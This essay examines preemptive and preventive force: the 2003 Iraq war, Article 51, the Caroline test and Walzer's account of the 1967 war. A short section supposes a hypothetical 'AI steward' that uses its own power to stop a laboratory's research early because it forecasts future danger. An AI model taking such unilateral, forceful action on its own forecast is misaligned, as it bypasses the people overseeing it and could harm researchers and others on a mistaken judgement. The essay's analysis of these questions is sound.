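# Preventive and preemptive force: the 2003 Iraq war as a precedent, for states and for an AI steward

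## What is the difference between preemptive and preventive force?

Preemptive force is military force that a state uses against an attack it believes is about to happen, while preventive force is used against a danger that is not yet imminent but that the state expects later, perhaps in months or decades. In both cases the state strikes first and claims to be defending itself. The two differ in how far off the danger is, and therefore in how much anyone can know about it. The distinction is old, but it became widely disputed in public in 2002 and 2003, when the United States announced a policy of striking first and then invaded Iraq to eliminate weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

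RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preemptive from preventive force by motive. A state that preempts wants to strike first rather than second, while a state that acts preventively wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects its enemy to gain military strength relative to it.

### One rivalry at four moments

Suppose that two neighbouring states, A and B, have been enemies for years, and that A is deciding whether to attack.

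At the first moment, B's crews are fuelling missiles aimed at A's cities. If A hits the launch sites now, almost everyone would call it preemption. The strike meets even the US Department of Defense's narrow definition, which requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, writes that in a case like this the enemy has already decided on war, and a state in A's position can only try to disrupt the attack, or absorb it and then respond.

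If B is instead massing its army on the border, with no missiles involved, a strike by A is still usually called preemptive. The standard example is June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt while Egyptian forces were gathering in the Sinai desert. Keller and Mitchell, in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, call it a textbook case. But with troops on the border, A can be less sure than it was with the missiles that B has committed itself to attacking, because the troops may be there only to frighten. The Pentagon's wording would require A to be certain. RAND's researchers think that is too strict for analysis and count a strike as preemptive if the attack looks likely, whether or not the strike would be legal. Even so, they regard the 1967 war as arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the past century. In October 1973, Israel again considered striking Egypt first but held back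 because the political harm outweighed the military gain.

At the third moment the border is quiet, but B is building a plant that could give it nuclear weapons in a few years. If A bombs the plant, the strike is preventive, because B cannot attack with weapons it does not yet have and A is acting on a forecast. The usual example is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Even when the danger is distant, A may have only a short time in which bombing would still work, and Israel's leaders saw the Osirak decision this way. Imminence, the condition that an attack is about to occur, can be read either as closeness in time or as the last chance to stop the attack. On the second reading, some raids on weapons plants come closer to preemption, though ordinary usage still calls them preventive.

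Finally, suppose that B isn't building anything in particular but is growing stronger, and A's generals calculate that in ten years they would lose a war they could win today. An attack for that reason is preventive war in its classic form. German leaders reasoned this way in 1914, when they thought that industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, that their ally Austria-Hungary would keep weakening, and that a great European war was coming anyway. They had overestimated Russia's growth. Gray would class some of these cases as precautionary war, in which the attacker doesn't firmly believe that a threat is developing but acts on the suspicion that one might emerge some day. Most writers call both kinds "preventive".

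These moments lie on a sliding scale, and RAND's researchers use "anticipatory attack" to cover all of it. A has to find out different things depending on how near the threat is. When the threat is immediate, the relevant weapons already exist and A can try to count them, but it is harder to learn whether B means to use them now. When the threat is distant, the weapons that matter are future ones, and there is no order to attack for a spy to discover, so A has to infer B's intentions from general beliefs about its leaders or form of government. RAND's researchers remark that such general intentions may be comparatively simple to estimate. They are right in that the estimate requires fewer specific facts, but this also means that fewer specific facts could ever correct it.

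Preventive force can also rest on a weaker belief than preemptive force, which a state uses when it thinks its enemy will attack. A state that acts preventively may think only that its enemy might attack, and that the result would be too terrible to risk.

Some first strikes are neither preemptive nor preventive. If A attacks because B is weak and A wants its land, that is simply aggression. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 to keep the US fleet from interfering with its planned conquest of Southeast Asia, and RAND's study leaves the case out for that reason. The study also treats strikes within a war that has already begun as a separate category. In the 2003 invasion, coalition aircraft hit Iraqi communications to keep Iraq's leaders from ordering missile or chemical attacks. Those strikes were a preemptive battlefield tactic, although the war as a whole was preventive.

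Preventive force can range from killing one person to overthrowing a government. One small-scale example is the killing in 1990 of Gerald Bull, an engineer who was designing a giant gun for Iraq that could have reached Israel. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whose work Keller and Mitchell introduce, counted twenty-four preventive attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes between 1942 and 2003. His list includes Allied strikes on German and Japanese programmes during the Second World War, which RAND's stricter definition would probably exclude, so such counts depend a good deal on the definition used.

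### "Preemption" in the American usage of 2002

The George W. Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 promised action against some threats before they were fully formed. It called such action preemption, but most scholars would call it prevention. By RAND's test, the Iraq war would have been preemptive only if Iraq had seemed about to launch an attack that the United States could not have preempted later.

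Keller and Mitchell think blurring the two terms was politically useful. Preemption has a respectable place in law and preventive war does not, so an official who uses the words almost interchangeably, as they report Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did, can defend preventive war as if it had the same legal standing. Gray makes much the same complaint and suspects that some of the misuse was deliberate, even though he believes that the United States should occasionally wage preventive war. His agreement makes it harder to discount Keller and Mitchell's chapter for its hostility to the administration.

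In *The Ethics of Preventive War*, Chatterjee introduces two contributors, Jean Bethke Elshtain and Chris Brown, who hold that the traditional boundary between preemption and prevention is too rigid for terrorists and hostile regimes with access to weapons of mass destruction. Elshtain would broaden the idea of imminence, and Brown defends a wider notion of preemption. They may be right that force is sometimes justified earlier than tradition allowed. But broadening the definition does not make forecasts more reliable, so the two terms are worth keeping even for someone who would permit both kinds of attack.

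### The rules on force

Whether force is classed as preemptive or preventive also has legal consequences. Under Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, member states "shall refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force". This ban has two exceptions.

Self-defence is one exception to the UN Charter's ban on force. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must immediately report what it does to the Council. Read literally, Article 51 would make a threatened state wait until it had been attacked. A high-level panel that reported to the United Nations in 2004 said that long-established law lets the state act earlier if the attack is imminent, no other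 means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. Lawyers call this anticipatory self-defence. They usually judge it by the Caroline test, an American standard of 1841 under which the need to act must be instant and overwhelming.

The other exception is authorization by the Security Council. Under Article 39 the Council may determine that a "threat to the peace" exists, and under Article 42 it may authorize armed force if it considers that sanctions and other peaceful measures would be inadequate. The threat need not be imminent, so preventive force can be lawful, but only the Council can authorize it. Nine of the fifteen members must agree, and any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The 2004 panel said that states with good evidence for preventive action should bring it to the Council. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, the state by definition still has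 time to try persuasion, deterrence or containment, and to raise the military option again.

Gray disputes this reading. He thinks Article 51 is open enough to interpretation that preventive action is "legal, or legal enough". He concedes that the law would then place no constraint on a state's resort to force. This is a serious weakness in an interpretation of a treaty whose members promised to give up force, and both RAND's researchers and Chatterjee describe the prevailing law in narrower terms.

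A war's legality does not settle whether it is right. Philosophers judge that using just war theory, a long tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. The entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six requirements for going to war, all of which a state must meet. Four of them matter most for first strikes.

- *Just cause.* The state needs the right kind of reason. The Oxford Handbook chapter *Last Resort and Proportionality* limits this to resistance against a great evil.
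- *Last resort.* War must come after the alternatives, though this does not oblige a state to try each of them in turn. Gray's version is that the state must expect the other instruments to fail.
- *Necessity.* No less harmful means would do. The Handbook chapter treats last resort as this same idea applied to the decision for war: fighting must be the least evil way to stop the evil in question. Necessity also limits how much force a state may use once it has decided to fight.
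- *Proportionality.* The harm that the war does must not be excessive for the danger it averts. A war can fail this condition as a whole even if its soldiers fight each battle with restraint.

The more distant the danger from B, the harder it is for A to meet the conditions. If B's missiles are on the launch pad, A has an obvious cause and hardly any alternatives. If B's plant is half built, A could still negotiate, press for inspections or impose sanctions, and it would have to show that these will fail. If B is merely growing stronger, it is hard to name the evil that A would be resisting. A's attack would almost certainly kill people in all three cases, but it is less certain to save lives when the danger is more distant. Chatterjee gives similar reasons for setting a stricter standard for prevention than for preemption: states are more likely to misjudge the danger, and a permissive rule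 would invite wars based on baseless fear or pretexts.

### Iraq in outline

The United States published a new National Security Strategy in September 2002, about six months before the Iraq war. In October, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programmes. UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November after almost four years away. The Security Council had demanded that Iraq verifiably end its weapons programmes, and its resolutions raised the possibility of armed intervention. But in early 2003, according to the Stanley Center, its members could not agree on whether force was justified. The United States, Britain and their partners invaded in March 2003 without that agreement. *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* (Steinberg, 2005) describes the new strategy as underpinning the decision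 to invade, which the administration defended by pointing to weapons that Iraq might someday use against the United States or give to terrorists. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme.

### The AI steward

An AI steward is a hypothetical AI system that people have entrusted with protecting civilization from catastrophe. It is more capable than they are, and it is aligned, meaning that it really does pursue the aims they gave it. It might have to decide whether to act early, because it might foresee dangers years ahead and have the power to stop them. Suppose it expects a line of laboratory research to let a small group create a deadly pandemic in five years, though nobody in the laboratory yet intends any harm. That case is much closer to the half-built plant, or the rival who is merely growing stronger,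 than to missiles on a launch pad. A steward that always waited until a danger was imminent would lose much of the benefit of its foresight. The UN Charter binds states and has no provision for such an agent. The just war conditions developed as advice to rulers, but the reasons behind them concern the people whom force would harm, and that harm is the same if a machine made the forecast.

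## What does the Caroline test require, and is it the law?

The Caroline test comes from a dispute over a small American steamer that British forces burned in December 1837. The sentence lawyers now quote is from a letter that Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote more than three years later, demanding that Britain justify the raid. Lawyers still disagree about whether that sentence is legally binding.

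### The raid

Late in 1837, rebels rose against British rule in Canada. William Lyon Mackenzie, who led them in Upper Canada (now southern Ontario), fled to Buffalo, New York, after a failed march on Toronto. He recruited Americans there and occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River with more than 500 men (Occelli, *Sinking the Caroline*, 2003). The island was Canadian, though several historians have placed it on the American side (Watt, *The case of Alexander McLeod*, 1931). The rebels fired a cannon at the Canadian shore. President Martin Van Buren wanted to keep the United States neutral, but his marshal in northern New York told him that only an armed force could stop supplies from reaching the island.

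On 29 December the Caroline, a privately owned steamer of forty-five tons, carried men and weapons there from the American bank. Colonel Allan McNab, who commanded the local British forces, decided to destroy her while she lay at Navy Island, in Canadian waters. According to Kearley, in *Raising the Caroline* (1999), she had returned to the American side by nightfall, and McNab ordered the attack anyway. Around midnight a party in small boats boarded her at her mooring near Fort Schlosser, which was only a tavern, set her on fire and cast her adrift. Some accounts report several deaths, but Watt found proof of only one, that of an American named Amos Durfee. Watt also notes that the ship sank a mile or two above Niagara Falls, although most writers say she went over them.

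### The letters of 1838 to 1842

Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, defended the raid in February 1838 as necessary for self-defence and self-preservation. In May, Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, demanded redress. He argued that self-defence required a necessity that was "imminent and extreme", and that Britain had faced no imminent danger. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, took more than three years to answer.

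The dispute might have faded if New York had not arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, in November 1840 and charged him with murder and arson. Britain replied that the raid was an official act, for which no American court could try an individual. Palmerston told Fox to leave Washington if New York executed McLeod, whom a court there eventually acquitted. Webster, who took office in March 1841, accepted the British argument about McLeod but still objected to the raid itself. On 24 April 1841 he wrote to Fox that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain would also have to show that its forces had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive".

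In July 1842 Webster was negotiating a general settlement with Lord Ashburton, a special British envoy, and sent him the same passage. Ashburton answered the next day that they were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law", and he used Webster's phrases himself. But he insisted that the facts of the raid satisfied those principles. He also regretted that Britain had not explained and apologized at once, and in August Webster let the matter drop, although the two governments still had not agreed on whether the raid met the standard.

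### Necessity, proportionality and imminence

The words "no choice of means" state the necessity condition. Webster said Britain would have to prove that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not wait for daylight, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough.

Green, in *Docking the Caroline* (2006), examined how states have applied the condition since 1945 and found them less strict than Webster. A state need not try every peaceful remedy before it fights, as long as it has no reasonable alternative to force. In 1981 the Seychelles drove out a band of mercenaries without negotiating, and every member of the Security Council commended it. A state's survival need not be at stake either, since most governments accepted Britain's recapture of the Falkland Islands in 1982 as self-defence.

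A claim of self-defence can still fail because the force was not necessary. In 2003 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, rejected the United States' claim that it had acted in self-defence when it attacked Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (Squire Law Library, 2017) quotes the judges as noting that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but apparently never about military activity on the platforms. It presumably would have mentioned the platforms if it had thought them so dangerous.

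The proportionality requirement comes from Webster's demand that an act of self-defence stay within the necessity that justifies it. He did not explain how to measure proportionality. Green finds that states judge it mainly by the force needed to stop the attack, though they give some weight to the attack's size. In 2006 Russia and Israel both judged Israel's campaign in Lebanon against its defensive purpose and reached opposite conclusions. Overthrowing a government is usually disproportionate. Other states condemned the American interventions in Grenada and Panama as disproportionate, but they largely accepted the one in Afghanistan in 2001. Before any attack, a state can compare its response only with a forecast of the attack, so if it exaggerates the danger, it will also exaggerate how much force it may use.

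The condition of imminence comes from "instant" and "no moment for deliberation". Two barristers who discuss the strikes on Iran in the Law Gazette take it to mean that the attack must be a few hours or a day away. Webster's words are stricter if read literally, because a government that has time to give an order has had a moment to deliberate. The English jurist John Westlake objected in 1894 that having time to think should not matter if thinking could only confirm that force was needed. He was right, because a state that can do nothing useful with a week's warning is in no better position than a state with an hour's warning.

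### Did the raid meet the test?

Ashburton thought the raid met Webster's standard as well as any comparable case in history. The insurgents held Canadian soil and were firing on the Canadian shore, the steamer was bringing them men and arms, and the American authorities could not stop it. Lord Campbell, a British lawyer of the time, compared the steamer to a rebel gun battery on the American bank, which he thought British troops would plainly have had the right to capture. The jurist Robert Phillimore wrote in 1854 that the British plea was "a complete vindication" if its facts were right.

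Webster answered that the ship was moored and that unarmed men were asleep on board. He did not believe that the raiders had to come at night, or that they had to burn the ship when they could have seized her. McNab had originally planned to destroy the steamer in Canadian waters, which also counts against the raid. If he expected her to make another trip, he could have waited for it without entering the United States. Waiting might have let one more load of men and weapons reach the island, but that danger was hardly overwhelming, and McNab had had hours to consider it. The raid therefore fails the test as Webster worded it. McNab has a better case under the looser standard that Green finds in modern practice, provided that he had no practical way to stop the steamer at the island.

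The raid was also probably not anticipatory, although it is the most famous precedent for striking first. The legal scholar Craig Forcese argues in *Destroying the Caroline* (2018) that the insurgents had already invaded Canada and were shelling it, so lawyers today would see the raid as a response to an attack in progress. In his review of the book, Green accepts that this is a strong case, stronger than he had previously thought. He leaves some room for the older view that the raid was anticipatory, since the steamer had stopped for the night and the next delivery had not begun.

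### From a letter to a textbook rule

For about a century lawyers used Webster's formula more narrowly, as a rule about when a state may use force inside the territory of another state that has done it no wrong. Kearley traced it through the textbooks and found that nineteenth-century American authors usually put it in their chapters on neutrality, while British authors put it under self-preservation. Lawyers then had little need for a general test of self-defence, because states could lawfully go to war for almost any reason.

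In 1938 Robert Jennings, later a judge of the International Court, called the Caroline case the "locus classicus", or standard authority, of the law of self-defence. Kearley thinks Jennings was referring only to intervention abroad, but later writers quoted the phrase without that limit.

The formula gained judicial authority after the Second World War. At Nuremberg, defendants claimed that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. The International Military Tribunal measured the claim against Webster's words and rejected it. The Tokyo tribunal did not cite the Caroline, but it accepted that the Netherlands had lawfully declared war on Japan before being attacked, because a Japanese attack was demonstrably imminent.

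In the 1960s some textbooks began applying the Caroline formula to self-defence of every kind, and by the 1990s this had become common. The UN Charter had already taken away the general freedom to go to war, which made the limits of self-defence much more important. Kearley objects that applying the formula this broadly can have absurd results. A country invaded in an uninhabited region might have to negotiate before fighting back, because the invasion did not threaten its survival. This objection works against Webster's literal wording, but much less against the reasonable necessity that Green describes.

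### Was the formula ever customary law?

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Green sets out the case, much of it drawn from Occelli, that Webster's formula was not such a rule in 1837. States at the time claimed a wide and rather vague right of self-preservation. In 1807 Britain attacked the Danish fleet and bombarded Copenhagen because it feared what Napoleon might do from Denmark, and the government called this necessary for the nation's preservation. Ten years later the United States occupied Amelia Island and invaded Florida, both Spanish, and claimed self-defence each time. None of these actions would likely pass Webster's test, so he was holding Britain to a standard his own country had not kept.

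States did not noticeably change their conduct after 1842. In 1923 Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu over the murder of an Italian, and the diplomats who dealt with the dispute held the occupation lawful. Two governments also cannot make law for all the others by exchanging letters. Occelli argues that Webster and Ashburton never really agreed on the law. In her view, Ashburton adopted Webster's wording as a diplomatic courtesy because both wanted to avoid a war. Contemporaries could see the politics too, and *The Spectator* reported in September 1842 that the correspondence had brought the question "to a compromise".

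Green rejects the argument from motive. States always act partly from political interest, and if that disqualified what they say about the law, there would be no customary law. He finds the historical argument more plausible but doesn't think it settles the formula's legal status today. Later governments can turn an old phrase into law by treating it as law, whatever its original status.

He therefore looked at what governments had said since 1945. They had seldom mentioned the Caroline or quoted Webster, and the International Court had never done either. But every state in his study that claimed self-defence accepted that its force had to be necessary and proportionate, and the Court has repeatedly described both conditions as customary law. Some of these states accepted the conditions only in words. South Africa, for example, said that its 1985 raid into Angola was limited by necessity,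 and most other governments disagreed. Such statements are good evidence that a rule exists, but they don't show that states obey it.

Green concludes that the formula is a useful guide to the law but not the law itself, and he repeats that view in his review of Forcese. His evidence is much stronger for necessity and proportionality than for imminence. A rule about imminent attacks matters only if a state may act before an attack, and the International Court has never decided whether it may, as the Law Gazette article points out.

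### Three readings of Article 51

The disagreement turns on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

On the strictest reading, a state may use force only after an armed attack. Brazil, the Soviet Union and Pakistan took this position in the Security Council in 1981, when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. The advantage of this reading is that outsiders can usually tell whether an attack has taken place. The disadvantage is that the victim must suffer the first attack, which might be nuclear. Rosalyn Higgins, who later became president of the International Court, argued that common sense cannot require a state in the nuclear age to accept its fate passively because of an ambiguous text.

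Other lawyers stress the word "inherent" in Article 51. They think the article preserved an older right to act against an imminent attack, best known from the Caroline formula. The UN's High-level Panel of 2004 took this view and saw no need to rewrite the article.

States have rarely relied on it. Britain sent troops to Jordan in 1958 to protect it from an attack that had not yet come, and Jordan stressed that the threat was imminent. Even in 1967 Israel mainly claimed to be answering attacks that had already begun. The debate over Osirak offers some indirect support, since Ireland, Niger, Sierra Leone and China objected that the threat to Israel was not imminent. They would have had less reason to say so if they thought imminence made no difference.

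The most permissive reading would let a state use force against a distant danger on its own judgement. The American strategy of 2002 moved in this direction by proposing to "adapt" the concept of imminent threat. Green notices that this wording undercuts the legal claim, because proposing to adapt the imminence requirement implies that it exists. When the United States, Britain and Australia formally justified the Iraq war to the Security Council in March 2003, they relied on the Council's own authorization, not on a right to strike distant threats. The 2004 panel rejected such a right, even against a state that was acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, because every state could then claim it.

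Governments' statements and actions fit the imminent-attack reading best, but only slightly better than the strict one. Very little supports the permissive reading.

### Close in time, or the last chance?

If a state may act against an imminent attack, how early it may act depends on whether "imminent" means that the attack is close in time or, as Israel argued over Osirak, that this is the state's last chance to act. John Yoo, an American law professor who had served in the Bush administration's Justice Department, argued in 2003 that the customary requirement of imminence does not mean closeness in time.

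In a harder case than a reactor, State B already has a nuclear missile on a lorry hidden in a forest. Its crew can launch within ten minutes of receiving an order, and its rival, State A, would see no change beforehand. A's spies have found the lorry today, but it will move tomorrow, and A will probably not find it again.

If imminence means closeness in time, A cannot show that an attack is imminent until the missile is in the air, because B might launch tonight or never. B's ability to launch on ten minutes' notice does not show that B is about to do so. If it did, nuclear-armed rivals would always be about to attack each other.

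If imminence means the last chance to act, A may strike today. The idea appeals mainly because it deals with the lack of warning. But A may be about to lose its last chance even if B has no plan to attack and keeps the missile purely to deter A. Nuclear-missile submarines are also hidden, can also fire with little warning, and seldom come within an enemy's reach. If a fleeting opportunity were enough, any navy that located a rival's submarine would be allowed to sink it in peacetime. The rule would also favour states with poor intelligence or weak air forces, because their last chance comes earlier and they could strike sooner than a stronger state facing the same danger.

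The last-chance reading therefore needs a separate condition about how likely the attack is. Gregory Travalio, a law professor whom Occelli quotes, would drop imminence but require a substantial likelihood that the threat will materialize before anything short of military force can remove it. Under this standard, A would need both a closing window to act and evidence that B intends to launch, such as an intercepted decision. Here A has no such evidence and may not strike, even though waiting could prove disastrous if B does launch.

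Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, tried to combine these considerations in 2012. He published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups such as terrorist organizations. Under them, whether an attack is imminent depends on all the circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
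- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
- whether there will be other chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

A state does not need to know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, but it must have a reasonable and objective basis for believing that one is imminent. Britain's attorney general endorsed the list in 2017.

Two factors on Bethlehem's list support A's case: the harm would be enormous, and A may never get another chance to act. But the list sets no numerical threshold for the probability of an attack. When a terrorist group has struck repeatedly, its past attacks provide much of the evidence that another is coming, whereas B has never attacked anyone. If A's government applied the list to B anyway, the size of the possible loss and the prospect of losing its chance to act could easily persuade it to act on a weak forecast.

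## Where did Walzer draw the line between just and unjust first strikes?

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1977) argues that a state may strike before an attack is imminent, but only against an enemy that is already threatening it. He starts from what he calls the legalist paradigm, which treats states much like citizens under domestic law. Aggression is a crime, and only resistance to it justifies war. A state may fire the first shot if it knows an attack is about to come. But Webster's formula from the Caroline dispute reduces this right to a reflex, like throwing up one's arms before a blow. Governments often have days or weeks to decide whether to strike first, and Walzer thinks people sympathize with a threatened state well before its last moment to act.

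Walzer therefore looked for a line between Webster's reflex and preventive war. He began by examining what was wrong with the old arguments for preventive war.

### The case for fighting early

From the seventeenth century on, European statesmen defended preventive war by appealing to the balance of power, an even distribution of strength that kept any one state from dominating the others. Francis Bacon advised rulers to watch whether their neighbours were gaining territory or trade. He held that "a just fear of an imminent danger" was a lawful cause of war even if nobody had struck a blow, and he counted dangers more than days away as "imminent".

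Walzer reduces the argument for preventive war to two claims. The first is that the balance of power protects Europe's liberties, so it is worth defending even at the price of some losses. The second is that defending it early greatly reduces those losses, because a state that waits must either give up its liberty or fight a larger war at worse odds.

One reply is that power is always shifting, so states that believed both claims would keep finding reasons to fight. Edmund Burke complained in 1760 that the balance of power had caused "innumerable and fruitless wars". On this view, states would do better to wait until a neighbour misuses its strength. Walzer finds the reply plausible but doesn't rely on it, because he doubts that anyone could work out which policy does less harm. That would mean comparing the wars states fought with the wars they could have avoided.

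### Vattel and the Spanish throne

Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist writing in the 1750s, tried to state when prevention was legitimate. His general rule was fairly strict. A just war had to answer an injury "either already done or threatened". But in a passage that Walzer quotes, Vattel was more permissive about a dangerous neighbour. If a state had shown signs of greed or ambition and was about to receive a "formidable augmentation of power", others could ask it for guarantees, and could use force if it raised difficulties about giving them.

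Vattel had the War of the Spanish Succession in mind. In 1700 the king of Spain was dying without an heir, and Spain offered the throne to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis already had a record of expansion, and he refused to exclude Anjou from the French succession, which meant one king might someday rule both countries. An alliance led by Britain went to war to prevent this. The case met all of Vattel's criteria, yet he conceded that the allies had turned out to be "too suspicious".

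Walzer thinks the criteria were wrong because nothing they listed was a threat. Spain had chosen Anjou for its own reasons, so France's gain in power was not evidence of a French plan. Louis's refusal to make promises showed at most that he hoped for a union of the two crowns. Britain could have drawn closer to Austria and waited to see what Louis did.

His deeper objection concerns the soldiers who would be attacked. When an army is massed to attack, its soldiers are already serving an aggressive purpose. The soldiers of a country that is only growing stronger may never be used against anyone, and a state that attacks them makes war on people engaged in "entirely legitimate" activities. More accurate forecasts would not fully remove this objection, because even if the neighbour would have invaded in ten years, the soldiers killed today had not yet threatened anybody.

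### The three conditions of sufficient threat

Walzer excludes boasts and insults as grounds for a first strike, along with the ordinary military preparations of an arms race, unless those preparations break an agreed limit. Even a violent incident may be an attempt to keep a quarrel small. Alliances, mobilizations, troop movements and blockades can count towards justifying a strike, depending on the circumstances.

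He draws the line at "sufficient threat", which has three conditions, each stricter than its counterpart in Vattel:

- *Intent.* The enemy shows "a manifest intent to injure". Vattel accepted a history of greed and ambition, but Walzer wants current and particular signs.
- *Active preparation.* The enemy is preparing for war to a degree that makes its intent a real danger. For Vattel a gain in power was enough.
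- *The risk of waiting.* Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, "greatly magnifies the risk". Vattel looked instead at whether the neighbour had refused to give guarantees about the future.

Walzer's conditions are also looser than Webster's. A government can meet them while it still has choices and time for debate, and Walzer declines to set a limit in days or weeks.

The third condition resembles the reading of imminence as the last chance to act, but the first condition still rules out a strike on State B's hidden missile, because B has given no current sign that it means to launch.

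### Three weeks in 1967

Walzer's main example is the crisis before the Six Day War. In mid-May 1967 Soviet officials spread reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. UN observers said almost at once that the reports were false, but on 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began moving them into the Sinai. Four days later it expelled the UN force stationed there. On 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that he was barring Israeli ships from the Straits of Tiran, which lead to Israel's southern port. On 29 May he said that Egypt's goal in a war would be to destroy Israel. The next day Jordan agreed to put its army under Egyptian command if war came, and Iraq joined the alliance a few days later. Israel attacked on 5 June.

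Walzer concedes that Egypt probably did not intend to start the fighting. Nasser would have considered it a great victory if he could close the straits and keep his army on the border without a war. Egypt could leave its regular soldiers there indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. If Israel had accepted the situation, it would have been open to attack at any time. Diplomacy was failing because the Western powers would not pressure Egypt.

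Walzer therefore calls the Israeli strike "a clear case of legitimate anticipation", although the danger was not "instant" or "overwhelming" in Webster's sense. He generalizes from this case that a state facing threats of war may use force if failing to do so would "seriously risk" its territorial integrity or political independence.

Walzer's application of his first condition is open to question, since he says Nasser probably had no immediate plan to attack. He answers that Nasser meant to endanger Israel, and that the troop movements had no more limited purpose. An intent to endanger is weaker than an intent to invade, but still much more specific than Louis XIV's ambition.

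### What if the facts were different?

Israel's cabinet made a stronger claim than Walzer did. In its 1967 decision to attack, quoted in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007), the cabinet said that three Arab armies were deployed for an attack that threatened Israel's existence. Kurtulus says many works call the strike preemptive, including a textbook by the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, but disagrees with them. By Kurtulus's definition, a preemptive war requires an acute crisis with both sides on high alert, offensive weapons that a first strike could destroy, and roughly equal offensive strength, and the situation in 1967 did not meet every condition.

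The historian Michael Oren argues that Egypt planned to attack on 27 May and Nasser cancelled the operation at the last moment. New Politics' *Looking Back at the June 1967 Middle East War* (2017) finds little evidence that Nasser ever approved it. Even if he did, a plan cancelled in May could not make an attack imminent in June. The article appeared in a left-wing American journal and is openly hostile to Israel's position, but much of its evidence comes from Israeli and American officials. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that Israel "decided to attack" Nasser and that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove he was about to attack.

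None of this weakens Walzer's argument much, because he had already given up the claim that an attack was imminent. The evidence about the danger of waiting is more damaging. President Lyndon Johnson told Israel's foreign minister that if Egypt attacked, Israel would "whip the hell out of them". The US National Security Council expected Israel to win even if it waited another week. Washington offered to pay for keeping the reservists mobilized, about $1 million a day, and thought a long mobilization would probably hurt Egypt more than Israel. The UN secretary-general believed that moving the UN force to Israel's side of the border might have averted the war, but Israel refused to allow it.

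Walzer could reply that a one-week forecast is weak evidence about a standoff lasting months, and that American money would not have returned the reservists to their jobs. He could add that a country may win a war and still suffer terribly from the enemy's first blow. But New Politics points out that almost any country could justify striking first if expecting higher casualties were reason enough. This evidence makes it doubtful that waiting would have greatly magnified the risk, so Israel's attack may have failed Walzer's third condition.

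Walzer's standard could still be right even if he misapplied it, but it would lose some of its support, because he derived it partly from the judgement that Israel had acted justly. He had defended the attack in public while campaigning against the Vietnam War, and he told Haaretz (2026) that some people found this inconsistent and that he wanted to explain the difference. The example justifies loosening Webster's rule only if Israel was in grave danger but no attack was imminent. Israel would hardly have needed a looser rule if an attack was hours away, and its own attack was not clearly just if it was fairly safe.

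Walzer himself has blurred this point. In his Carnegie Council talk *Arguing About War*, Walzer (2004) gave Israel in 1967 as the classic example of a state responding to an attack "literally on its way". His book is more careful, and the evidence supports it better.

### How serious is a serious risk?

Suppose a state has massed its army and promised to destroy its neighbour. The neighbour's analysts put the chance of an attack this year at one in ten and the chance of losing the resulting war at one in twenty, so the chance of conquest is one in 200. Walzer's formula allows the neighbour's leader to call that a serious risk because the country could lose so much, or not to because conquest is unlikely.

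Walzer admits that a word like "seriously" leaves much to human judgement. He thinks this is unavoidable, since political leaders do make such judgements and other people don't uniformly condemn them for it. He also said, in an interview with Kupfer (2026), in *On War*, that international law and just war theory might better be thought of as shaping "judgements rather than practice". This view is more comforting for a critic writing after a war than for a cabinet deciding whether to start one, because the cabinet has to judge its own fears.

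The conditions about intent and preparation protect against unjust first strikes better than the formula does. A frightened government can easily exaggerate a risk, but it is harder to invent a mobilization that other countries can observe. If the formula is used alone, only the phrase "threats of war" covers intent and preparation, and a loose reading of it would permit many of the first strikes Walzer wanted to exclude.

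### Walzer on Iraq

In *No Strikes*, published in The New Republic in September 2002, Walzer called the proposed Iraq war preventive. Nobody expected Iraq to attack "tomorrow or next Tuesday", he wrote, so there was nothing to preempt. He assumed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, so his opposition did not depend on the discovery after the invasion that Iraq had no such stockpiles.

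Walzer allowed that modern weapons might have narrowed the gap between preemption and prevention. He thought Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor might have been justified, because bombing the reactor once it was running would have endangered civilians for miles around. Iraq was also formally at war with Israel and openly hostile to it. In 2002, he thought Israel and some of Iraq's other neighbours might still have a case for preventive action, but the United States did not. He added that UN inspectors could destroy materials too dangerous to bomb.

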